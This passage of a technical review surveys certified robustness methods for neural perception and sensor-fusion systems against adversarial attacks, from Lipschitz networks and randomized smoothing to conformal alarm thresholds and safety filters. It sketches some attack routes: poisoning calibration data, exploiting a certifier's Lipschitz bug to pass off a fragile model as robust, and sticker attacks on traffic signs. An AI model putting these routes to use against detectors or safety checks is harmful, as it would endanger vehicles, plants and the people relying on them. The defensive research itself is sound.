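In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the stated radius. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000.

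| Images | Certified radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues improved on earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by as much as eight percentage points at radius 1. But the network they trained for that radius misclassifies most images even without an attack. More data may help only slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

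These networks also classify whole images, whereas a car has to locate several objects. Researchers have begun to build Lipschitz-bounded networks that label each pixel of medical images. Many current detectors use transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the older convolutional networks.

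### Counting altered pixels in two sensors

Both methods measure an alteration by its total length, which is awkward when the inputs have different units. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead counts altered elements, such as pixels, lidar points or frames of sound. The attacker may change up to r₁ elements of the first input and r₂ of the second at the same time, to any values. Li and colleagues call MMCert the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input.

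MMCert removes data at random instead of adding noise. For each input i, it separately and randomly keeps kᵢ of the nᵢ elements and discards the rest. It then runs the model on what remains, repeats this many times, and takes a vote over the predictions.

The proof depends on how often a random selection misses every altered element. For changes that replace existing elements, that probability is

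s = ∏ᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A selection that misses all the altered elements is identical to one from the original input, so the model gives the same answer. At worst, all the other selections used to vote for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is therefore safe if

pA − pB ≥ 2(1 − s).

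Suppose a camera and a depth sensor each supply ten pixels, the program keeps one from each, and the attacker can alter one in each. Then s = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the winner must lead by 38 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 15% is enough if those are the true probabilities.

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested this on recordings of people expressing emotions, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. When the attacker could alter eight frames of each type, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of the recordings. A method designed for single inputs, which made one random selection from both sets of frames combined, certified none. When the attacker could alter ten frames of each type, MMCert also certified none. It still certified more than 40% of recordings when the attacker could only add ten frames of each type, and more than 60% when the attacker could only delete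 ten of each.

The fall to zero follows from the settings. The program kept five image frames and 1,000 audio frames in each selection, so with eight altered frames of each, s is about 0.61 and the winner needs a lead of 78 points. With ten of each, it needs 93 points. But the researchers took only 100 selections and required 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote could establish a lead of at most 87 points. With more selections, the program could certify predictions against more altered frames, but at most 11 of each, because beyond that s is less than one half and the required lead is more than 100 points.

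In a second experiment, a model had to find the road in KITTI driving scenes from a camera image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The program kept 9,000 camera pixels, about 2% of the camera image, and 1,000 depth pixels. Each pixel of the result needs its own certificate, so the researchers used a statistical correction to limit the chance of wrongly certifying even one.

MMCert outperformed the older method at every combination of budgets tested, with up to 25 altered camera pixels and up to four times as many altered depth pixels. The same formula limits any certificate with these settings to 35 altered camera pixels, even if the depth image is intact. Keeping fewer pixels would raise this limit but give the model even less information.

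How many elements to keep from each sensor matters most when the attacker can alter more of one sensor than the other. The researchers found it best to keep fewer elements from the more exposed sensor, as long as this didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

MMCert covers coordinated attacks, because its proof allows for every combination of changes within the two budgets. This includes physically consistent combinations, but only if they affect very few elements. A sticker on a nearby road sign could cover thousands of pixels and so exceed the budget.

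### Turning or moving a car

A certificate can cover much larger changes if it is limited to one kind of change. When the car ahead turns by a few degrees, thousands of pixels and lidar points change together, but they all depend on one angle. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors against every angle or distance in a range.

They use two criteria. Detection certification guarantees that the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. Overlap certification guarantees that the reported 3D box and the true one have an overlap score of at least 0.5, calculated from volumes instead of areas.

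COMMIT adds normal noise to both inputs, with standard deviation σₓ for pixel values and σₚ for lidar coordinates. A detector produces numbers such as a confidence and the position of a box, so the program takes the median of each number over the noisy copies instead of a vote. It then extends the guarantee from single angles to the whole range:

1. It divides the range into small intervals.
2. It measures how much the image and the lidar points change across an interval. Call the largest changes Mₓ and Mₚ.
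3. It combines them into d = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).
4. At each dividing angle, it finds the confidence at percentile Φ(−d) of the noisy results. The lowest of these values is a lower limit on the median confidence at every angle in the range.

The separate noise levels matter because the two sensors may change by very different amounts. Suppose that Mₓ = 0.2 and Mₚ = 0.03. With σₓ = 0.5 and σₚ = 0.1, d is 0.5 and the program uses the 31st percentile. If both noise levels were 0.1, d would be about 2 and it would have to use the 2nd percentile, where the confidence is likely to be much lower. If both were 0.5, the guarantee would improve slightly, but the added noise might scatter the lidar points too widely for the detector to recognise the car. (The figures are invented.)

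For overlap, the program calculates upper and lower limits for each coordinate of the box, then works out the smallest overlap that any box within those limits could have.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that readings within each interval deviate no further than one would expect from the readings at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it for every scene.

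They tested five detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, on 62 scenes for turning and 62 for distance. Each table cell gives the percentage of scenes with certified detection, followed by the percentage with certified overlap.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 10° either way | Turned up to 30° either way | 10 to 15 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
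| SECOND | Lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |

Huang and colleagues report that fusion improved certified overlap by 53.23% over single-sensor detectors. That figure is for CLOCs at 30 degrees, where it had certified overlap in 33 of the 62 scenes and neither single-sensor detector had any. At 10 degrees, fusion did not improve certified overlap, because SECOND also reached 100% with lidar alone. The paper reports a gain of 25.19 points for detection at 30 degrees, but its table implies 24.19.

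The table lists MVX-Net's certified detection rate at 30 degrees as 99.71%, which can't be right because no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage. The rate is also higher than the 93.55% that the same smoothed detector achieved under actual attacks, and a certified rate should never exceed a measured one.

A car needs certified detection and certified overlap at once. At 10 degrees, CLOCs had both in 55 of the 62 scenes. At 30 degrees, the published totals show only that the number was between 2 and 31. The other fused detectors had certified detection but no certified overlap, so their boxes could be badly wrong.

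Fusion did not always help, either. When the distance could vary from 10 to 15 metres, FocalsConv had no certified detections, while the camera-only detector had them in 27% of scenes. Huang and colleagues suspect that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features.

Some of the zeros are due more to weak proofs than to weak detectors. When the researchers tried many angles up to 10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv and MVX-Net both kept enough overlap in every scene, but COMMIT certified none of the scenes. Other researchers are trying to narrow this kind of gap. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter certificates for smoothed classifiers from how quickly their output changes near a particular input.

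The experiments also did not test COMMIT's uneven noise, because they used the same noise levels for both sensors, 0.25 for turning and 0.5 for distance.

### Combining unlike inputs

Certificates computed separately for each input can't be combined into a certificate against changes to both. Suppose that a model gives the right answer on 90% of noisy copies and needs at least 50%. A change to either input might remove up to 30 percentage points. Either change alone leaves at least 60%, so each input has a valid certificate, but both changes together could leave only 30%.

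In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for numerical and discrete inputs don't generally combine, and derive a joint one. Their main example is a safety filter that judges an image and text together. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace words or parts of words in the text.

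To find the worst case, they calculate the ratio of each noisy copy's probability with the attack to its probability without it. Because the noise in the image is independent of the noise in the text, the ratio for the pair is the image's ratio multiplied by the text's. The worst possible model answers correctly on the copies that the attack makes rarer and fails on the ones it makes more common. The program therefore looks for a threshold where the copies with lower ratios make up the measured share of right answers, then calculates how much smaller their share would be under attack. With text alone, many copies can have the same ratio, so there may be no exact threshold. The continuous noise in the image removes these ties.

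The joint guarantee was only slightly weaker than the separate ones. The average certified image radius was 3.99 with image smoothing alone and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. Text smoothing alone covered an average of 3.26 appended tokens, and the joint method covered 3.07.

These averages come from 100 examples chosen because at least one method could certify them. The filter flagged an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looked unsafe. This low threshold makes unsafe inputs much easier to certify, but it probably causes more false alarms on safe ones.

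In these examples, the image and the text also each looked safe alone and became unsafe only together. Delattre and colleagues tried MMCert-style subsampling on them and could certify none, however much of the input they kept. Discarding parts of each input apparently destroyed the combination that the filter had to detect. Fused sensors might have a similar problem if a detector needs particular camera pixels and lidar points together.

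They suggest that their method could also apply to fused sensors, but they didn't test this. The closest experiment used census records, which mix numbers with categories. Water plant data has a similar mix, since tank levels are numbers and valves are open or closed. When no category could change, more than 30% of the census records had a certificate for numerical changes of length 1.9. When two categories could change, no record had a certificate for numerical changes longer than 0.75.

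### What a certificate would cover on the road

Even a certified rate of 100% describes only the inputs that the researchers tested. Huang and colleagues propose certifying a detector before release and then running only its smoothed version in the car. The car would still add noise and take medians, but it would have no certificate for the scene in front of it.

Certifying that scene with COMMIT would be difficult even with unlimited computing power. The method requires the camera and lidar readings for the car ahead at each of hundreds of angles. A simulator can turn the car and record the scene again, but on a road the program would have to predict those readings, and errors in the prediction could invalidate the proof.

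Computing time is also a problem. To cover 30 degrees in each direction with 95% confidence, COMMIT divided the range into 600 intervals and used 1,000 noisy samples for each, or 600,000 per scene. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification of image classifiers by nearly a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with calculations on a simplified local model. The same speedup would reduce 500 seconds to about 50, but a lidar typically completes a scan in a tenth of a second or less.

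Lipschitz-bounded networks are fast enough, since the certificate needs only one run of the network, but their strongest results so far are for classifying photographs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes certifying a model with several kinds of input from end to end as challenging.

A certificate for one kind of change also gives no protection against another. MVX-Net had certified detection in all 62 scenes when the car ahead could turn by up to 10 degrees, but in Shahriar and colleagues' tests, a one-frame lidar delay ruined the precision of the unsmoothed version. COMMIT's certificates don't cover a false timestamp, a printed camouflage or an object on the roof. Developers could extend the method to other changes that can be described with a few numbers, such as an angle or a distance. A new pattern would take many more numbers to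 describe, because the attacker can choose the colour of every part of it.

### The limit set by genuine scenes

Better proofs and faster computers could relax many of these limits, but not the one that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) state in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*: "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere." That limit follows from the definition of a certificate.

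Let A and B be two genuine scenes that need different answers, such as an empty road and the same road with a pedestrian on it. Suppose that their readings are a distance D apart and that a model answers both correctly. If the model has a certificate of radius R_A for the first scene, every input within that distance gets the answer "clear". If it has a certificate of radius R_B for the second, every input within that distance gets the answer "pedestrian". No input can get both answers, so the two regions can't overlap, and

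R_A + R_B ≤ D.

The limit can be tight when the important difference is faint. Imagine a pedestrian at dusk who covers 250 pixels and differs from the background by only five brightness levels out of 255. The distance between the two images is then about 0.54. A certificate of 0.64 for the empty road, as in the first example, would prove that the detector misses this pedestrian. (The figures are invented.)

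When a certificate counts altered pixels, the size of the object sets the limit instead. An attacker who can change any 30 pixels can replace a distant pedestrian who covers 30 pixels with background, which makes the image identical to one of an empty road.

COMMIT can cover large changes without breaking this rule because all the scenes in its range need the same answer. A car turned by 10 degrees is still a car, however many pixels change. A certificate can therefore be large, as long as it stops before any scene that needs a different answer.

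A certificate cannot safely cover an attack that imitates a genuine scene. If the road is empty and the attacker supplies the readings of a road with a pedestrian, a certificate could cover the attack only by guaranteeing the answer "clear" for those readings. The car would then fail to report a real pedestrian who produced the same readings.

The car also doesn't have the readings it should have received, so it can calculate a certificate only for those it did receive. This means a phantom pedestrian can have a valid certificate. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

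The limit applies only to scenes that the attacker can make look alike. If an untouched lidar gives different readings for an empty road and a road with a pedestrian, a certificate could in principle cover every change to the camera image. A detector that uses only the lidar would have such a certificate, but it would lose any information the camera adds. As with guarantees about state estimates, the inputs that the attacker cannot alter must be enough to determine the answer.

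### When the certifying program is wrong

A certificate based on a sound theorem can still be wrong if the program that computes it contains a mistake. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks and found three faults that an attacker could exploit.

A bug in the calculation of Lipschitz constants had the most striking effect. Tobler and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust, and then rescaled its weights in a way that left its answers essentially unchanged. The certifier calculated constants that were far too small, and reported that the network was correct and robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. The researchers then found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could exploit this bug by publishing a fragile model and advertising it as robust.

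Another bug affected ties. If all the scores are equal, the lead is zero, so the certified radius should be zero, but the program certified such outputs at any radius. An attacker who knew the network could search for an input that produced a tie. The remaining bug came from rounding. For networks with extremely small weights, the computer could round a Lipschitz constant down to zero, which makes the network appear immune to every change.

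The design also relied on power iteration, a common way to estimate the most a layer can enlarge a change in its input. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the radius too large. If the true value is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, the computed radius is 25% too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. Their program computes guaranteed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, then compares the lead in each of the network's outputs with those bounds. It calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The Dafny tool verified both stages.

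The verified certifier handles only simple, fully connected networks. The researchers used it on classifiers for small images and acknowledge that some rounding issues remain. Larger systems may be more prone to them. LipNeXt, for instance, trains with low-precision numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A verified certifier for fused sensors would also have to check the random sampling, the statistics and, for a method like COMMIT, the calculation of how the readings change from one angle to the next.

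## Guarantees about alarms and about safe behaviour

Conformal calibration limits how often a detector raises false alarms, and safety filters restrict what a vehicle does when its estimate of the world may be wrong. These methods give guarantees about things that a certificate for one prediction doesn't cover, such as how many false alarms a water plant's operators should expect next month or whether a car will stay in its lane.

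### Setting an alarm threshold

Conformal calibration works with any detector that gives stranger readings higher scores. The standard version, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, has four steps:

1. Train the detector on some of the normal data.
2. Use it to score n other normal readings.
3. For a target false alarm rate α, set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
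4. Raise an alarm whenever a new reading scores above the threshold.

With 99 normal scores and a 5% target, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal reading is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, counting from the smallest, which has a probability of 5 in 100.

The proof assumes that the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how the detector works. But readings taken over time often aren't exchangeable, because each resembles the one before, seasons change and instruments age.

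The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 scores the operator might have collected. About one set in ten would put the threshold so low that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 8%.

Guaranteeing a lower false-alarm rate requires more normal scores. With 99 scores, the lowest usable target is 1%. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many for an industrial plant. For a detector that scores a reading every ten seconds, that is roughly one false alarm per million readings. A conformal guarantee at that rate would need about a million normal scores, or nearly four months of clean operation.

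### A limit on false alarms only

The guarantee does not cover how often the detector catches an attack. A detector that scored readings at random would meet the 5% target and catch 5% of attacked readings. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) makes the same point about a related target, a limit on the share of alarms that are false. A detector can meet that target by never raising an alarm.

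Koistinen and colleagues' tests on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, show that a detector can meet its false alarm target without detecting attacks reliably. With a conformal threshold, their graph neural network caught 20 of 41 attacks at the target false alarm rate of 0.1%. On normal recordings from two years later, the rate rose to about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. Recalibrating on the newer recordings lowered the rate again, but the detector then failed to catch attacks effectively in recordings from 2019. A version that monitored only network traffic also met the 0.1% target and apparently caught nine attacks, but its alarms pointed to the wrong devices, and Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had caught them by chance.

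Attackers can also undermine guarantees that depend on correct answers under attack. Conformal methods can make a classifier list several possible labels and guarantee that the list usually contains the right one. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that if an attacker makes the right label look unlikely enough, the lists almost never contain it.

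The calibration data need protection too. Suppose that five of the 99 supposedly normal readings came from an unnoticed attack and have the five highest scores. The threshold, which is the 95th smallest score, then comes from the attack, and the detector will ignore any reading with a lower score. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) finds that contamination usually reduces both false alarms and detections. An attacker who inserts readings with unusually low scores could instead lower the threshold and push false alarms above the limit.

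### A digital twin of Melbourne's pedestrians

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, September 2026) combines a conformal threshold with a physical law. It builds a digital twin, a model of a real system that is updated with live measurements. The twin uses hourly counts from 58 sensors in Melbourne to estimate how many people walk along each street in each direction. The network has 9,842 street segments, counting each direction separately, and only 1.18% of them have a sensor.

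Every hour, the twin predicts the flows, compares the predicted counts with the reported ones and corrects its estimate for the metered streets and those nearby. It also uses a conservation law. People don't appear or vanish at a junction, so

(people arriving) − (people leaving) = s,

where s allows for building entrances, stations and car parks. The model learns s within limits, because otherwise it could explain away any imbalance by inventing an entrance. The detector's score is

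z = (mismatch with the counts) + λ × (violation of the conservation law),

with both terms squared. Setting λ to zero switches off the physical check.

The standard conformal threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of hours but gave them in 2.4%, because pedestrian activity isn't exchangeable from one season to the next. An adaptive version raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet hour. It gave false alarms in 1.1% of hours, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average rate.

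The adaptive rule treats true and false alarms alike, so a long attack could also raise the threshold until the alarms stop. Something similar happened when the researchers ran the detector on pandemic data, in which pedestrian numbers collapsed. It raised alarms in 42% of hours in the first month, but adjusted to the new level in only 19 days. This adjustment is useful when behaviour has really changed, but dangerous during a sustained attack.

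### How much the conservation law helps

To measure the benefit of the law, the researchers searched for false counts that would distort the estimated flows as much as possible without an alarm. The simulated attacker knew the whole system. Their attack margin is

1 − (worst distortion with the law) / (worst distortion without it).

An attacker who controlled one counter could make the twin put 9.4% of pedestrian traffic in the wrong place without the law and 4.3% with it, a margin of 0.54. With 20 counters, about a third of the total, the attacker could misplace 62.8% of traffic without the law and about 51% with it, so the margin fell to 0.19.

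These figures come from a search for attacks, so they are estimates, not certificates. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the protection to the conservation law. When they replaced the street map with a network based only on distance, the margin for five counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09.

However, the law alone doesn't rule out any increase in a count. Each counter reports the total for both directions, so 100 invented pedestrians could be 50 walking each way, which leaves every junction in balance. The protection must therefore depend on how this twin spreads a false count across nearby streets. The real street map evidently helps with that, but another twin with the same law could have a very different margin.

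The detection results compare methods at the same false alarm rate, with five counters under attack. For coordinated false counts, the twin with the law had a median delay of 31 hours before an alarm, compared with 93 for the best published detector and 95 for the twin without the law. When the attacker optimised the counts against the detector, the twin's median delay was 64 hours, and the published detectors typically raised no alarm within a week.

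Chance may account for much of the 64-hour result. At a false alarm rate of 1.1% an hour, half of all periods without an attack would have an alarm within about 63 hours if false alarms were independent. In practice they may come in bursts, which would make the wait longer. Measuring the delay with no attack under way would settle the question. The 31 hours for coordinated attacks is well below 63, so it is better evidence that the physical check works.

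Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues write that "certification remains thin" for learned detectors. They found only one guarantee, which concerns the timing of readings rather than a physical law.

### A certificate for a window of readings

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) provides that guarantee. It certifies that no sufficiently small change to a window of readings can switch an alarm on or off, even when the window covers many sensors and the attacker alters all of them at once.

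The certificate measures changes with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses one series in time to match another as closely as possible before adding up the differences. If a pump starts one step late, a step-by-step comparison gives a large error at that step, but DTW can align the two starts and leave almost no error.

Randomized smoothing of the anomaly score gives an ordinary certified radius r, which the method converts into a DTW radius:

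e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise.

M is the largest difference between any reading and those within a few steps of it, and R combines these differences over the whole window. With r = 0.5, R = 0.3 and M = 0.1, the formula gives 0.31. If the signal varies quickly, R is likely to exceed r, in which case the DTW certificate covers nothing.

The conversion doesn't protect against any new attacks. Its proof shows that every series within the DTW radius is also within the ordinary radius, so the original certificate already covered it.

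The formula as printed also seems to overstate the guarantee. It effectively assumes that the attacker concentrates part of the change on a single time step, but an attacker can spread it over all of them. For example, 50 readings might alternate between 0 and 1, while a false series reads 1.5 in place of each 0 and −0.5 in place of each 1. The ordinary distance between them is about 10.61, but the DTW distance is only about 4.1. If r is 10.6, the false series is just outside the ordinary certificate, yet the formula gives a DTW radius of 6.96, which includes it. A safe radius would be r − R, or about 3.5. The published radii may therefore be too large.

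Those radii were also small. On one water dataset, the detector with the largest share of nonzero radii had them for 99.46% of windows, and its average radius was 0.189. On a spacecraft dataset, two of the three detectors had nonzero radii for only 51% of windows, with averages below 0.04. On a computer server dataset, quadrupling the noise raised the average radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but cut the F1 score from 0.624 to 0.315.

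Liu and colleagues also tested attacks with a DTW distance of up to 1.0, far beyond the average certified distance. Their detector did better than an ordinary smoothed one on all four datasets, with an F1 of 0.464 compared with 0.392 on the server data. These scores are measurements rather than guarantees, and they are point-adjusted, so a single alarm during an attack counts as detecting all of it. In Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues' tests, even detectors that missed most of an optimised attack had point-adjusted scores between 0.91 and 0.96.

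### GUARDIAN

A vehicle can sometimes stay safe without knowing exactly where it is. If every position consistent with its readings is near the left edge of the runway, steering right is safe. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses this idea to protect a vehicle whose neural network estimates its state from images or other readings. The attacker may change every number in the input by at most ε.

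Before the vehicle moves, a program calculates which states are safe. The method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbances. It gives each state x a value

V(x) = min( c(x), max over controls u of the min over disturbances d of V(next state) ),

where c(x) is negative if x itself breaks a safety rule. If V(x) is zero or more, some sequence of controls can keep the vehicle safe whatever the disturbances do. The filter then repeats these steps as the vehicle moves:

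1. It takes the received input and considers every input within ε of it, which must include the true one.
2. A verification tool calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's estimate over all those inputs.
3. The filter widens the bounds by the network's largest error on unaltered inputs. The true state must now lie inside them.
4. It checks the control that the ordinary controller proposes. If the next state would have a value of at least zero from every state within the bounds, the control goes through.
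5. If not, the filter substitutes the control with the best worst-case outcome.

The safety proof requires an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, limits on the disturbances, and a safe starting state. It covers only one control input, such as a rudder angle. Near the boundary of the safe region, moving that control in one direction must help from every state that might be dangerous. The filter has to check as it runs that the bounds on the vehicle's state are narrow enough for this to hold. The condition fails, for example, if an aircraft might be near either edge of the runway, because neither steering left nor steering right is safe in every case.

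The error limit in the third step may be the hardest assumption to justify. Rober and colleagues say that developers can determine and verify it after training. But testing many images doesn't prove that the limit holds for every possible image of a real runway.

### Tests in simulation

The first test used an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second, which had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. Its network received images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter, as did 100,000 simulated paths from other possible starting positions. Computing each step took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available. For a short stretch, the bounds included positions off the runway, but the filter applied the sharpest possible right turn, which was safe from every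 position where the aircraft could actually be.

The second test comes closer to a coordinated attack on several sensors. A vehicle estimated its position and velocity from its distances to four landmarks, and the attacker could falsify all four distances by up to 0.05 metres. The vehicle left the safe area in some runs with a standard reachability filter, which treated the estimate as exact, but stayed inside with GUARDIAN in all 20 runs for each of two landmark layouts. The attack caused larger errors when most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, because that layout gave little information about movement across the diagonal. GUARDIAN's bounds were wider in that layout, and it steered the vehicle further from the edge of the safe area.

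The third test compared GUARDIAN with three earlier filters on a system with a single position, which had to stay between −1 and 1. One earlier filter broke this limit, and the other two were more cautious than GUARDIAN. When Rober and colleagues doubled the permitted attack, all three earlier filters lost their guarantees or stopped working, while GUARDIAN stayed safe.

### What wider bounds cost

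A larger ε covers more attacks but leaves the vehicle less room to move. By the equations for the third test, a filter with ε = 0.1 has to intervene when the estimate falls to about −0.6, because the true position could already be −1. With ε = 0.2, it has to intervene at about −0.24. When there is no attack, the system gives up much of its range without any benefit.

How much room the system loses depends on the sensor. An input error of 0.1 changes the estimate by about 0.02 near the upper limit and about 0.4 near the lower limit. GUARDIAN therefore lets the system approach the upper limit closely. A filter that assumed the largest error everywhere would keep the same margin at both limits.

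Larger systems would be harder to protect. The reachability calculation usually divides the possible states into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 steps for each variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion. A car's camera also has millions of pixels, compared with the 128 in the taxiing test.

### When a few sensors may report anything

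GUARDIAN allows for small changes to every input. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) instead allows for arbitrary changes to as many as s sensors, without assuming that any particular sensor is uncompromised. Its filter calculates the possible states for each choice of s compromised sensors, then looks for a control that is safe in all of them.

A safety filter needs less redundancy than recovering the true state does. It requires only s-sparse observability, rather than 2s-sparse observability, because it does not have to determine which of several candidate states is the true one. For example, if a drone may be 2 or 5 metres from a fence, hovering is safe in both cases.

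The guarantee also requires a linear model, a limit on the noise and, at every moment, a control that is safe for all the candidates. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is hard to verify, and under some attacks no such control exists. In their drone tests, the filter commanded zero velocity when it couldn't find a safe control. The tests included flights with a real drone, which behaved safely under attack only with the filter. An earlier paper, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), derives conditions for safety under such attacks but doesn't allow for noise.

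### The guarantees compared

The table includes MMCert and COMMIT, the certificates for fused models, and the recovery of a system's state from partly false readings.

| Guarantee | What it promises | Changes covered | Main assumptions | Several inputs at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | A limit on false alarms | None | Old and new normal scores are exchangeable | No protection |
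| State recovery | The true state, if there is no noise | Any values from up to s sensors | Known linear model, 2s-sparse observability | Yes, up to s |
| MMCert | The same answer | A limited number of altered elements in each input | The attacker keeps to both limits | Yes |
| COMMIT | The car is detected, or its box is accurate enough | One kind of movement, such as turning | Readings between the tested angles vary as expected | Yes, as that movement alters them |
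| Time-series certificate | The same alarm decision | Small changes in DTW distance | The calculated radius is valid | Yes, all sensors in the window |
| Secure safety filter | The system stays safe | Any values from up to s sensors | Linear model, limited noise, s-sparse observability, a control safe for all candidates | Yes, up to s |
| GUARDIAN | The system stays safe | Each input number changes by at most ε | Known motion, limited estimation error, one safe direction of control | Yes, all of them slightly |

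None of these methods can confirm that an attacker has stayed within the limit. If someone changes a GUARDIAN input by twice ε, the filter still calculates bounds, but the true state may lie outside them. A conformal alarm can't fill this gap because it doesn't guarantee that it will detect the attack. Developers therefore have to justify each limit separately from the proof, for example by showing that an attacker who controls one sensor's data link can't reach the others.

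## Road trials, incidents and official requirements

Developers could learn which limits on an attacker are realistic by attacking finished vehicles, but researchers have rarely attacked several sensors at once in such tests. The two best-known cases of coordinated deception outside the laboratory are false satellite positioning signals and the Stuxnet sabotage of centrifuges. In both, the attackers deceived conventional equipment and the people who relied on it, rather than a learned model.

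### Few tests outside the laboratory

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. It counts only 15 with real-world tests, and fewer that cover varied weather and lighting. The figure of 15 may be too low, because the review's table marks real-world conditions as missing for only about 14 of the 48 studies.

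The shortage is clearer for fused systems. Only seven of the 48 studies attack sensor fusion, and three of those alter a single sensor. The other four alter at least two sensors together, but the table gives real-world conditions for only two of them. In one of those two, Zhu and others used physical objects to mislead camera, lidar and radar at once.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of the experiments. Attacking a fused system requires expensive equipment to synchronise changes to several sensors, and manufacturers rarely let researchers examine the fusion software. Road tests also need a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car. Simulators are a poor substitute because they are designed for developing driving software and lack realistic models of attacks on sensors. Few research groups have all the necessary expertise in signal processing, machine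 learning and automotive engineering. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, used a simulator because real vehicles would have been expensive.

Another cause is the belief that fusion is secure simply because it is redundant. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they describe. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) likewise write in a conference poster that nobody has thoroughly validated fusion against lidar attacks in practical driving systems.

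Laboratory results can understate or overstate an attack's real effect. In Lyu and colleagues' simulator, an older camouflage appeared almost harmless, although it worked fairly well on a real car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but could still leave the complete driving system's behaviour unchanged.

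### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The broadest published test of commercial cars concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that use a camera to read stop signs, speed limit signs or both. They tried to hide signs from the cars with three published sticker attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars.

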